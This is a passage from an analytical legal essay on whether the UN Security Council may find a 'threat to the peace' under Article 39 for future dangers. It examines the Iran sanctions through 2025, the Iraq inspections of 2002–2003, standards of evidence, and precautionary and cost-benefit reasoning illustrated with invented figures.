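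The IAEA's reports did not clear Iran as fully as Mottaki suggested. Inspectors can count the material a government declares, but they could not say that Iran had no undeclared material, because it had hidden parts of its programme before and was not giving them enough access to reconstruct what it had done. Wolff quoted the IAEA's report on this point.

Iran's strongest legal claim rested on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The usual reply is Article 103 of the Charter, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement. Three weeks after resolution 1696, Reed concluded in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2006) that the resolution undermined Iran's legal basis for resisting suspension. Coffey quotes Reed as saying that Article 103 clarifies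 the matter "without room for dispute".

As Coffey shows, it is open to dispute whether Article 103 overrides the right Iran was asserting. Article 103 refers to conflicting obligations, not rights. It also refers only to agreements, so it may not override general international law, which Iran could say is the ultimate source of the right. In the Lockerbie case, Judge Rezek wrote that Article 103 was not designed to operate against customary law, and Judges Oda and Bedjaoui took similar positions.

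Iran's argument probably fails despite these distinctions. In its 1992 order in the same case, the Court as a whole treated Libya's claimed rights under the Montreal Convention as displaced, at least for the time being, so the difference between rights and obligations did not help Libya much. Article 41 would also hardly work if a state could defeat a sanction by invoking a right under general international law, because sanctions are meant to interfere with activities, such as trade and transport, that states are normally free to carry on.

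But Article 103 gives priority only to valid obligations, so an order to stop enriching would prevail over Article IV only if the order was lawful. Reed's argument therefore does not answer the objection that the order was unlawful because the Council never found a threat.

### Sanctions after the weapons work had stopped

On 3 December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published a summary of a new National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007. In 2005 they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

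The finding was narrower than the headlines suggested. By "nuclear weapons programme" the agencies meant secret uranium work and weaponization, which is turning nuclear material and know-how into a usable weapon. They excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz, which was still growing, although enrichment is usually the harder part of making a weapon. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon, and that it would probably become technically capable of producing enough highly enriched uranium for one sometime between 2010 and 2015.

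Three months later, on 3 March 2008, the Council adopted resolution 1803 with no votes against. According to the United Nations, most members explained their votes by saying that Iran had failed to comply and that the IAEA could not guarantee the programme was peaceful. The American representative said that the regime would pose "a greater potential danger" if it had nuclear weapons. The sub-committee on Spain had used very similar language in 1946 to explain why Article 39 did not apply. Indonesia abstained because Iran was by then answering the agency's questions and more sanctions did not seem the best course, but it did not argue that the Council lacked the power to impose them.

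The Council also took a position on how early inspectors may examine a new plant. Iran had gone back to an older rule that let it wait to submit designs until shortly before nuclear material arrived, while the agency wanted them as soon as Iran decided to build. In resolution 1803 the Council wrote that the agency's right to verify design information was "not dependent on the stage of construction". Inspection is much less intrusive than sanctions, but the Council was still concerning itself with plants under construction as well as finished ones.

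The danger seemed to grow in September 2009, when the United States, France and the United Kingdom revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and again in February 2010, when Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to send part of its uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, but the other powers thought the deal came too late and covered too little. The next month, Brazil and Turkey voted against the new sanctions in resolution 1929. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) reported that they and Lebanon saw the sanctions as a failure of diplomacy.

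In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some activities had continued after that, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

If that is right, the organized weapons effort had been over for more than two and a half years when the Council first ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. A critic can fairly say that the Council imposed nearly a decade of sanctions over a danger that had already receded. Its defenders can fairly answer that Iran caused much of the uncertainty by hiding the evidence that would have settled the matter, and that enrichment was shortening the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it changed its mind. Both points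 suggest why diplomats were comfortable with the word "risks", which was accurate whether or not Iran wanted a bomb.

### The agreement of 2015

In July 2015 Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and to keep only a small stock of it, in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 and ended the earlier resolutions in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps.

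In resolution 2231 the Council again made no determination. It called the agreement a "fundamental shift" in its handling of the issue, and said that the agreement's provisions should not set precedents for other states. Under the resolution, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. Coffey calls this a "reverse veto", because a permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

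President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The United States tried without success to use the notification procedure in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, most of them arguing that a country that had left the agreement was no longer a participant.

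### The attacks of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel described the programme as a threat to its existence and said Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Council it had acted in collective self-defence.

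By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. There was much less evidence that it had decided to build them. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and in June the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. The two attacking governments were therefore treating the capability itself as the threat, which the Council had avoided doing explicitly for nineteen years. The Council did not do so now either. It adopted no resolution on the attacks, whereas in 1981 it had condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

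On 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. The three European governments regarded the six old resolutions as back in force from 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

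Iran, Russia and China do not accept this. They argue that the Europeans lost the right to notify because they failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and did not properly use the agreement's dispute procedure. In their view, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect, and the sanctions ended with it. The Europeans answer that they never left the agreement, and that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance.

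The wording supports the European position, which is clearly different from the American one in 2020. The procedure would have been useless if Iran could stop it by alleging that the other side had breached the agreement. The argument from fairness has some force, because Iran lost most of the benefits of the agreement while it was still keeping to the limits, but the Council did not make the procedure depend on who broke the agreement first. Each government now follows its own view, and two permanent members of the Council regard the sanctions as void.

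The sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 although nobody had asked the Council to find that Iran was a threat to the peace, and no majority had voted for new sanctions. They returned, with their old preambles, because the Council had decided ten years earlier what would follow if Iran failed to meet its commitments. Anyone who doubted in 2006 that "proliferation risks" met Article 39 has the same doubt about the restored sanctions, and may also doubt that the Council can settle the consequences of a future danger so far in advance.

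The Council did expressly find a threat in Iran's conduct in resolution 2817 of March 2026, but that resolution responded to strikes that had already taken place.

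## How strong must the evidence of a future danger be?

Article 39 requires the Security Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists, but the Charter sets no standard of proof and does not specify who must produce the evidence. This gap matters most for future dangers. Council members can usually agree that an army has crossed a border, but they may have only satellite photographs, purchase records and defectors' accounts of a hidden or half-built weapons programme. The IAEA's reports on Iran left members unsure, and several governments were wrongly confident about Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 and 2003.

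### Does "determine" mean "investigate"?

James Fry, who reads Article 39 as covering only actual threats, also relies on the verb "determine", which Coffey reports he takes to mean establishing something by research or calculation. On that reading, Council members who vote for a finding without looking into the facts have not determined anything. Coffey adds an argument from Article 34, under which the Council may investigate a situation "in order to determine" whether it is likely to endanger peace. If determining involves investigating there, it would be odd for the word to mean less in Article 39, where the consequences are much heavier. The equally authoritative French text of the Charter gives this reading some support, because its verb in Article 39, *constate*, normally refers to recording an established fact.

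But "determine" can also mean "decide", as when a judge determines a sentence. The drafters also gave the Council an express power to investigate in Article 34 and wrote nothing like it into Article 39. Even if Fry is right about the verb, it establishes only that there must be some inquiry, not how thorough the inquiry must be or whether a 60 per cent chance is enough.

The international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu makes a more practical case for investigation. Nasu argues that if the Council orders enforcement without an objective investigation when the facts are unclear, people will doubt its finding, and small states will fear that the great powers are abusing the Council. Nasu's example is the Lockerbie bombing. In 1992 the Council acted against Libya on the results of American and British inquiries, although neither government had put its evidence before an impartial body. Nine years later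 a Scottish court convicted one of the two Libyans accused and acquitted the other. The accusation was therefore at least partly sound, but the Council had no independent way of knowing that when it voted.

Investigation under Article 34 suits future dangers quite well, because its purpose is to assess how a situation may develop as well as what has happened. Nasu also argues that Article 25 obliges states to accept such an investigation. A government that shuts the inspectors out invites others to assume the worst, which gives it a reason to cooperate. (It may, of course, be hiding something other than the thing the inspectors are looking for.)

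Nasu is unsure whether the Council is ever obliged to investigate, and the veto is a good reason to doubt it. In a joint statement of 1945, the great powers said that a decision to investigate could start a chain of events leading to enforcement and was therefore subject to the veto. If the Council had to investigate before every finding on disputed facts, a permanent member could protect a friendly government by blocking the inquiry, without having to defend that government's conduct. The requirement could also be circular, because the Council may need force or sanctions to get investigators into a closed country but cannot use either until it has found a threat.

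### A political body in a hurry

The usual reply to Fry and Nasu is that the Council is not a court. Under Article 24, the members of the UN gave it primary responsibility for peace in order to ensure "prompt and effective action", and if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Few people would say that the Council should have waited for confirmation that North Korea's explosion of October 2006 was nuclear.

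Fry (2008), in *Dionysian Disarmament*, concedes much of this. The Council is political and could conceivably act without significant evidence, but it would lose whatever legitimacy it has if that became known. Fry proposes adapting the standards that courts use. The Council would need "clear and convincing" evidence where it threatens military action. For sanctions, a "preponderance of the evidence" might be enough, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Fry also suggests that the Council require corroboration of national intelligence, at least before military action, and ask one state to argue the case against the accused government and another to defend it.

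The accused government might not get to speak before the vote. Iran complained in 2006 that the Council had adopted resolution 1696 without first hearing from Iran, and India made a similar complaint in 1998. A hearing would take an afternoon, so time pressure is a poor excuse for refusing one.

A better objection to sending the whole question to judges is that they may take too long. Fry recommends roughly that course for disputes at an early stage in *Legal Resolution of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Disputes*. The book opens with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, asked the Soviet ambassador in the Security Council whether there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador answered that he was not in a courtroom, and Stevenson produced the photographs. That crisis lasted thirteen days, whereas the Lockerbie case was before the International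 Court for eleven years.

Fry's two standards would also work only if Council members reassessed the evidence before authorizing force. Otherwise, the Council could find a threat on a balance of probabilities in order to impose an embargo, then rely on the same finding to authorize force.

### Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Council determined the same day that this was a breach of the peace. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out, the Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it could not develop nuclear weapons. The IAEA and a new inspection body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), were to verify that Iraq complied. The Council did not need to find a future danger, because the invasion had already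 given it grounds to act under Chapter VII.

Iraq undoubtedly had chemical weapons. It had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions, mostly against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, according to Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), the final report of the American-led search for Iraqi weapons. In 1991 it still had thousands of short-range rockets, shells and bombs, hundreds of tons of chemical agent in bulk, and 50 nerve-agent warheads for a missile with a range of 650 kilometres. By UNSCOM's count, Iraq later destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of agent under the commission's supervision.

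Iraq also lied to the inspectors in its first declarations, and it admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme only in 1995. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed weapons that it had never declared, and afterwards it could not or would not produce convincing records of the destruction. So a government that had already lied to the inspectors now said it had got rid of its weapons and could not prove it. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

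### What the Council found in 2002

The Council adopted resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. In the preamble, it recognized a threat to international peace and security from "Iraq's non-compliance with Council resolutions" and from "proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles" (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). It then acted under Chapter VII.

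"Recognizing" is much closer to an express finding than anything in the Iran resolutions, though it is not quite "determining". The sentence about proliferation most naturally refers to Iraq's own weapons. It leaves open whether Iraq already had them, was making them or might make them later, so governments with very different beliefs could all vote for it.

The Council was more careful in the numbered paragraphs. It decided that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, in particular because Iraq had not cooperated with inspectors or completed the steps that resolution 687 required, but it did not decide that Iraq possessed any weapons. It gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, ordered a full declaration within 30 days, and sent inspectors back with the right to go anywhere, including the presidential palaces. Any false statement or omission would be a further breach, which the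 inspectors would report and the Council would assess.

Council members disagreed about what would follow. The American representative said that the text did not prevent a state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing UN resolutions. France welcomed the removal of any automatic resort to force, and China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report violations.

### What the inspectors and the invading states said

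Inspections resumed on 27 November under UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its staff were UN civil servants, which Fry thinks greatly improved its reputation for impartiality.

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence to the Council for over an hour. He said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. Fry complains that the other foreign ministers then read out prepared speeches, so nobody meaningfully examined the evidence.

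That is true of the meeting, but Blix examined some of the evidence nine days later. Blix (2003) explained in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that American analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as chemical decontamination vehicles and thought Iraq was clearing the site before an inspection. He said that the two satellite pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

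By then the inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and had found no banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix told the Council not to jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out. He said inspectors could report only evidence they could examine and present publicly, whereas governments had sources they could not reveal.

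At the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting*, on 7 March 2003, Blix reported that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile production units and no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, after an international panel of experts concluded that they exceeded the permitted range. Mohamed ElBaradei reported that industrial capacity at most Iraqi sites had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years. He said the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

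Blix did not say that Iraq had complied. The *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) had described the results of disarmament as very limited so far. According to the United Nations, some members insisted on 7 March that Iraq was disarming only because armies were gathering on its borders. Blix more or less agreed about the effect of the pressure, but said the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years.

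The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain had proposed a resolution stating that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, but they dropped it on 17 March because they could not find enough votes. Blix presented his plan for the remaining inspections that week, and UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections* reported that he was sad that time had run out. The invasion began on 20 March.

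### What Iraq turned out to have

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of mainly American, British and Australian specialists, searched the country after the invasion. Duelfer, who led it by the end, reported in September 2004 that there were no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and there was no credible indication that it had produced any since. The group also revisited 11 depots where intelligence agencies had noticed suspicious activity before the war, and found plausible innocent explanations for that activity, even at the depot that analysts had linked most strongly to chemical weapons.

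The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, notes that Duelfer allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained. Searchers did find a few old, abandoned munitions. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, he found no proof of biological stocks after 1991 and regarded Saddam Hussein's decision to give up the weapons as a tactical retreat.

Duelfer thought Saddam meant to start again once sanctions were gone. He estimated that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. A former Iraqi expert told the searchers that nerve gas would have taken up to two years and needed imported chemicals, which Iraq does not seem to have been buying. Compared with the nerve gas example, Iraq had no stockpile and had stopped work on producing one, but Saddam had kept the plans.

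The Council therefore made a smaller mistake than the invading states did. It correctly found that Iraq had failed to cooperate. It also recognized a threat from proliferation, which was defensible if it meant a danger that Iraq would rearm, but wrong if it meant that Iraq had weapons ready. The United States and the United Kingdom claimed that the weapons existed, and went to war while the inspectors who could have tested the claim were asking for more time.

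### How often a warning sign misleads

Intelligence agencies can reach wrong conclusions even from good warning signs. In an invented example, 20 of 100 suspected weapons programmes are real. A warning sign, such as unusual trucks at a depot, appears in 90 per cent of the real cases and 20 per cent of the others. The inspection results that follow are also invented.

The sign appears in 18 of the 20 real programmes. It appears in only 20 per cent of the 80 innocent ones, but that is still 16 programmes. Of the 34 programmes that show the sign, then, only 18 are real, or about 53 per cent. Someone who knew only that 90 per cent of real programmes show the sign might easily have guessed that 90 per cent of the programmes showing it are real.

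Now inspectors visit all 34 sites. They find proof of 15 of the 18 real programmes and miss the other three. They also wrongly report a weapons programme at one of the 16 sites that have none.

| Stage (invented figures) | Real | Innocent | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected programmes | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Warning sign appears | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Inspectors then report a programme | 15 | 1 | 94% |
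| Inspectors then find nothing | 3 | 15 | 17% |

On Fry's lower standard, 53 per cent is just enough for the Council to impose sanctions on all 34 governments, including the 16 that had done nothing. That figure falls far short of clear and convincing evidence. After an inspection, the cases divide sharply into two groups, and the Council would have good grounds for acting against one and leaving the other alone. The Council would still miss three real programmes, and whether a very grave danger justifies acting on weaker evidence is a separate question.

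The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons, and had deceived inspectors for years, so it was reasonable to begin with a higher suspicion. If 50 of the 100 programmes were real, the same sign would be right about 82 per cent of the time. Even after inspectors had found nothing, the chance would still be about 44 per cent. This helps explain how people could look honestly at Blix's reports in March 2003 and disagree. But a second round of inspections that was equally good and again found nothing would bring it down to about 12 per cent, which is a strong argument for giving him his months. (The second round has to be able to catch what the first one missed. If a site is so well hidden that no inspector will ever find it, going back adds nothing.)

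More warning signs help only if they are independent. With the original 20 real programmes, a second sign as good as the first would raise the chance from 53 to about 84 per cent. But if two agencies rely on the same defector, the second report adds nothing. Much of the case for Iraq's mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi in Germany, who later admitted he had made the story up.

Even a reliable estimate of 94 per cent is only the chance that a weapons programme exists now. The government may still never finish the weapon or use it. Inspectors can measure equipment and take samples, but they can tell us much less about what a ruler will want in five years. Fry suggests consulting outside experts and neighbouring states about intent. Neighbours often know a lot, but they may have reasons to exaggerate.

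### What expert bodies can and cannot supply

Under its statute, the IAEA reports to the Council when a state has not complied with safeguards, and notifies it of questions that fall within the Council's competence. It can also report that it lacks the access or records to give an assurance that nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has no authority to find a threat to the peace. Coffey concludes that a referral from the agency can only serve as a warning, and that the Council should have investigated Iran itself instead of relying on the agency's conclusions.

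The first half of this is right, but the second is too demanding, because the Council has no nuclear inspectors of its own and would probably have sent the IAEA back. The Council may rely on the agency for the facts, but it still has to explain why those facts amount to a danger.

Dangers often arise without a breach, so an inspector who looks only for breaches can miss them. The nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 were part of one of the most dangerous confrontations of the decade, but neither country had joined the treaties that would have forbidden them. Fry notes that Slovenia, a sponsor of the Council's response, accepted that the two countries had a legitimate argument that they had broken no treaty obligation. The Council still demanded that they stop testing.

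Experts do best when the Council gives them a precise question. Missile specialists from several countries agreed unanimously within two days that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile broke the rules, because the Council had set a range limit of 150 kilometres and the specialists had Iraq's own data. Nobody has set a comparable limit for what counts as a threat to the peace.

Inspectors also need tips from intelligence agencies, and those tips are useful mainly because inspectors can check them on site. Blix recalled that tips from a government had helped inspectors uncover important parts of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. In the new inspections, one tip led to a private house with documents on enriching uranium by laser, while others led to sites with nothing banned in them.

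When inspectors report that they cannot account for something, the Council has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In resolutions 687 and 1441 it put the burden on Iraq, which had invaded a neighbour, agreed to disarm and then lied about it. It would be much harder to justify doing the same to a government that had attacked nobody and had never agreed to inspections.

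## Can the Council act on precaution?

When inspectors cannot tell whether a danger is real, the Security Council has to choose between waiting for better evidence and acting on what it has. Regulators face the same choice over pesticides and pollution. For such cases, many governments have accepted the precautionary principle, which favours early action when the possible damage is grave or irreversible. The Charter contains no such principle, but some lawyers and officials have argued for something close to it under Article 39.

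### The principle in environmental law

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and Bandi (2023) dates its first appearance in international law to the World Charter for Nature of 1982. Governments gave it its best-known wording in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Some governments prefer the term "precautionary approach", which carries less legal weight than "principle", according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a guide from the Canadian research institute IISD.

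*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener 2006) distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle from stronger ones. In the weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction. A regulator may restrict a pesticide on suggestive evidence, but must still produce that evidence. In the strong form, the burden of proof moves to whoever wants to run the risk, so the manufacturer must show that the pesticide is safe before selling it.

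Applied to Article 39, the weak form of precaution would let the Council find a threat on incomplete evidence if the possible harm were grave or irreversible. Members with purchase records and satellite photographs of the suspected nerve gas factory could vote for a determination without waiting for an inspection. Under the strong form, the government would have to show that the factory made pesticide. If it could not or would not, the Council could treat the factory as a threat.

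The weak reading would change fairly little, because Article 39 sets no standard of proof and the Council has already acted on unconfirmed facts, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test. The strong reading would change much more, and an innocent government might be unable to satisfy it. Stern and Wiener point out that even if Saddam Hussein had disclosed some banned weapons, it would not have helped him, because people would have suspected he was hiding more.

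Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration doesn't fit Article 39 very well. It applies where there are already "threats" of serious damage, whereas under Article 39 the Council has to decide whether a threat exists. A supporter can answer that the Declaration uses "threat" for any plausible danger and that the Council may do the same, but that argument rests on the meaning of "threat" more than on the principle. A government under suspicion, unlike a pesticide, can also respond to regulation by hiding its factory, hurrying the work or retaliating.

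### The UN reports of 2004 and 2005

After the invasion of Iraq split the Council, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials to review the whole system of collective security. In its report, published by the UN in December 2004, the panel asked whether one state could attack another that was acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, before the danger became imminent. It acknowledged the arguments that some harms are too great to wait for and that bombing a reactor before it can spread fallout may kill fewer people.

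The panel still opposed any state acting alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It said a state with good evidence should take it to the Council. If the Council refused to act, the panel reasoned, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to ask the Council again later.

The panel concluded that the Council itself can act on precaution. It read Chapter VII as covering threats that are happening now or lie in the "imminent future or more distant future", and wrote that the Council could authorize force "before a latent threat becomes imminent". A latent threat here means a real danger that is not imminent.

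The panel proposed five criteria for deciding whether the Council should use a power it undoubtedly had. Members would ask whether the threatened harm was clear and serious enough to justify force, and whether averting it was the main purpose. They would also ask whether every non-military option had been explored, whether the proposed force was the minimum necessary, and whether acting was likely to have worse consequences than not acting. The panel admitted that the criteria would not produce agreement with "push-button predictability".

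Supporters of precaution often cite this report, but it only partly supports them. The panel accepted action against distant dangers, but a distant danger can be very well documented. For doubtful dangers, it called for credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent", a fairly demanding standard that leaves the burden of proof with the accusers. The panel also wrote that the Council may act whenever it "deems that there is a threat", but this does not help a member who is unsure whether a half-built factory is one.

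Annan adopted the panel's view in his March 2005 report to UN member states, *In larger freedom*. In a passage reproduced by Global Policy Forum, he wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, and that where threats are "not imminent but latent" the Charter gives the Council full authority to use force, including preventively. The United Nations yearbook for 2005 records his request that the Council adopt a resolution setting out its principles for using force, but the Council never adopted one.

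Heads of state and government meeting in New York that September agreed on a much vaguer text, the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). They reaffirmed in paragraph 79 that the Charter was "sufficient to address the full range of threats" to international peace and security, and that the Council had authority to mandate coercive action. They did not adopt the five criteria, and the paragraph does not mention latent threats or preventive force.

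That omission deprives the precautionary argument of important support. Under the Vienna Convention, an agreement among the parties about what their treaty means is a guide to interpreting it. If every UN member had endorsed Annan's sentence on latent threats, that would have been strong evidence that Article 39 covers dangers well before they are imminent. But a government that thinks a threat must be actual could accept paragraph 79 without changing its view. The two reports remain the considered opinions of a panel and a Secretary-General, neither of whom can interpret the Charter for the states that made it.

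### Proposals for a lower threshold

The closest thing to a precautionary reading of Article 39 for weapons is *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), by the American foreign policy specialists Slaughter and Feinstein. They argue that governments must revise or reinterpret "threat to the peace" to deal with nuclear and biological terrorism, and they propose a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from rulers who face no internal checks on their power. They reason that journalists and opponents can expose a weapons programme in an open society, but the rest of the world may discover the danger too late in a closed one.

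Slaughter and Feinstein think the Council could already call an attempt to acquire such weapons a threat if it wished. The duty would add a presumption in favour of acting early, and would "shift the burden of proof from suspicious nations to suspected nations". This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, limited to one kind of government. (They also use the phrase "precautionary principles" for limits on force, such as trying other measures first, so that precaution in their article both encourages action and restrains it.)

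The philosopher John Lango goes further in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations* (2005). He argues that merely possessing weapons of mass destruction, or even trying to acquire them, is a threat to the peace under Article 39. He applies this to every state, including Russia and the United States, whether or not it intends harm. He borrows four kinds of fault from American criminal law and holds that a government can threaten others intentionally, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

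Lango supports this with a hypothetical calculation in which each state with germ weapons has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally causing a catastrophic plague. The chance of at least one such accident is about 10 per cent with ten states and about 26 per cent with thirty. This increase is a reason the Council might treat the spread of weapons as a general threat, as it did in 1992 and in resolution 1540. It is a weaker reason to treat any particular government as a threat, because the thirtieth state adds only about three quarters of a percentage point to the total, and its own programme is no more dangerous than the first state's.

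Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had worked for Annan at the UN, offers four standards instead of a presumption: lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality. He presented them in a debate with Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, which appears in Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008). Doyle thinks the Security Council is the right body to decide on prevention and has a "perfect legal right" to do so, but that its members have no agreed standards for judging when they should.

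Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, explains Doyle's four standards. Lethality is the expected loss of life and property, and likelihood is the chance that the attack will happen. Legitimacy requires the Council to weigh the harm against the response, use the least force that will work and deliberate with other states. Legality requires both sides to comply with the law, so it matters whether the suspected government is breaking a treaty such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By these standards, Doyle approves of the 1977 arms embargo on South Africa and rejects the invasion of Iraq, because the sanctions on Iraq were working.

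Koh agreed that the Council needs standards, and wanted it to build a "jurisprudence of Article 39" by comparing each case with earlier ones. He strongly objected to another part of Doyle's proposal, which would let a state act alone after an unjustified veto.

Others have applied similar reasoning to the environment, where the precautionary principle began. In the *New York University Law Review*, Knight imagines that Brazil is destroying the Amazon rainforest and that this will, with a high degree of scientific certainty, shut down an ocean current and wipe out nearly all of Europe's agriculture. Knight asks whether the Council could stop the destruction. McIntosh, in a thesis for the University of Reading, concludes that the risk from climate change can reach the threshold of Article 39, partly on the ground that a founding treaty like the Charter should be read more broadly than an ordinary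 treaty. Because the science in Knight's case is nearly certain and the felling has begun, the case tests whether a threat to the peace must involve weapons more than whether the Council may act on doubtful evidence.

### A rule for weighing harms

Standards such as likelihood and lethality still leave members to decide how much of each is enough. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in the US Justice Department under President George W. Bush, offered one way to combine them. According to Stern and Wiener, he proposed replacing the usual test for self-defence with a comparison of costs and benefits. It would take account of the probability and consequences of an attack with weapons of mass destruction, how well the preventive measure would work, and the costs.

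The Council could use the same comparison. It would multiply the likelihood of the harm by the size of the loss and by the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and act if the result exceeded the burden of acting.

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice in the nerve gas factory example. An attack with the gas would kill 100,000 people, and experts put the chance of one at 1 per cent. An embargo on chemical equipment would halve that chance, preventing an expected 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 500 deaths. It would also cause shortages of medicine and clean water, which would kill an expected 50 people. The Council should impose the embargo, since it would prevent many more expected deaths than it would cause.

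If the chance of an attack is instead 0.01 per cent, the expected number of lives saved falls to 5. The embargo would still cause 50 deaths, so the Council should not impose it.

The table adds two measures. Inspections would remove a fifth of the risk and cause one expected death, perhaps from a helicopter accident. Bombing the factory would remove nine tenths of the risk but cause 2,000 expected deaths, mostly because it might start a war.

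| Measure (invented figures) | Expected deaths it causes | Expected lives saved at 1% | Expected lives saved at 0.01% | Likelihood at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.005% |
| Embargo | 50 | 500 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Bombing | 2,000 | 900 | 9 | about 2.2% |

At a probability of 1 per cent, the rule permits inspections and the embargo but not bombing. At 0.01 per cent, it permits only inspections. It therefore supports a good deal of precaution, but mostly through less harmful measures.

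A measure can pass the test and still be worse than an alternative. At a likelihood of 3 per cent, bombing passes because it would save an expected 2,700 lives and cause 2,000 deaths, a net gain of 700. The embargo would save an expected 1,500 lives and cause 50 deaths, a net gain of 1,450. Bombing becomes the better choice only when the likelihood reaches about 4.9 per cent. A member who compares bombing only with doing nothing will therefore support it at some likelihoods where the embargo would save more lives on balance.

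The likelihood estimate is the weak point. Experts can often tell an even chance from a small one, but very few could reliably tell 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent for an event that has never happened, and the case for the embargo depends entirely on that difference. The other figures are uncertain too, but seldom by a factor of a hundred.

### Small chances of enormous harm

The rule justifies almost any action if the possible loss is large enough. If all eight billion people could die, rather than 100,000, the rule permits bombing at a likelihood of about one in 3.6 million. Nobody can show that the chance of some imaginable catastrophe is lower than that, so under this rule any government with a laboratory could become a target.

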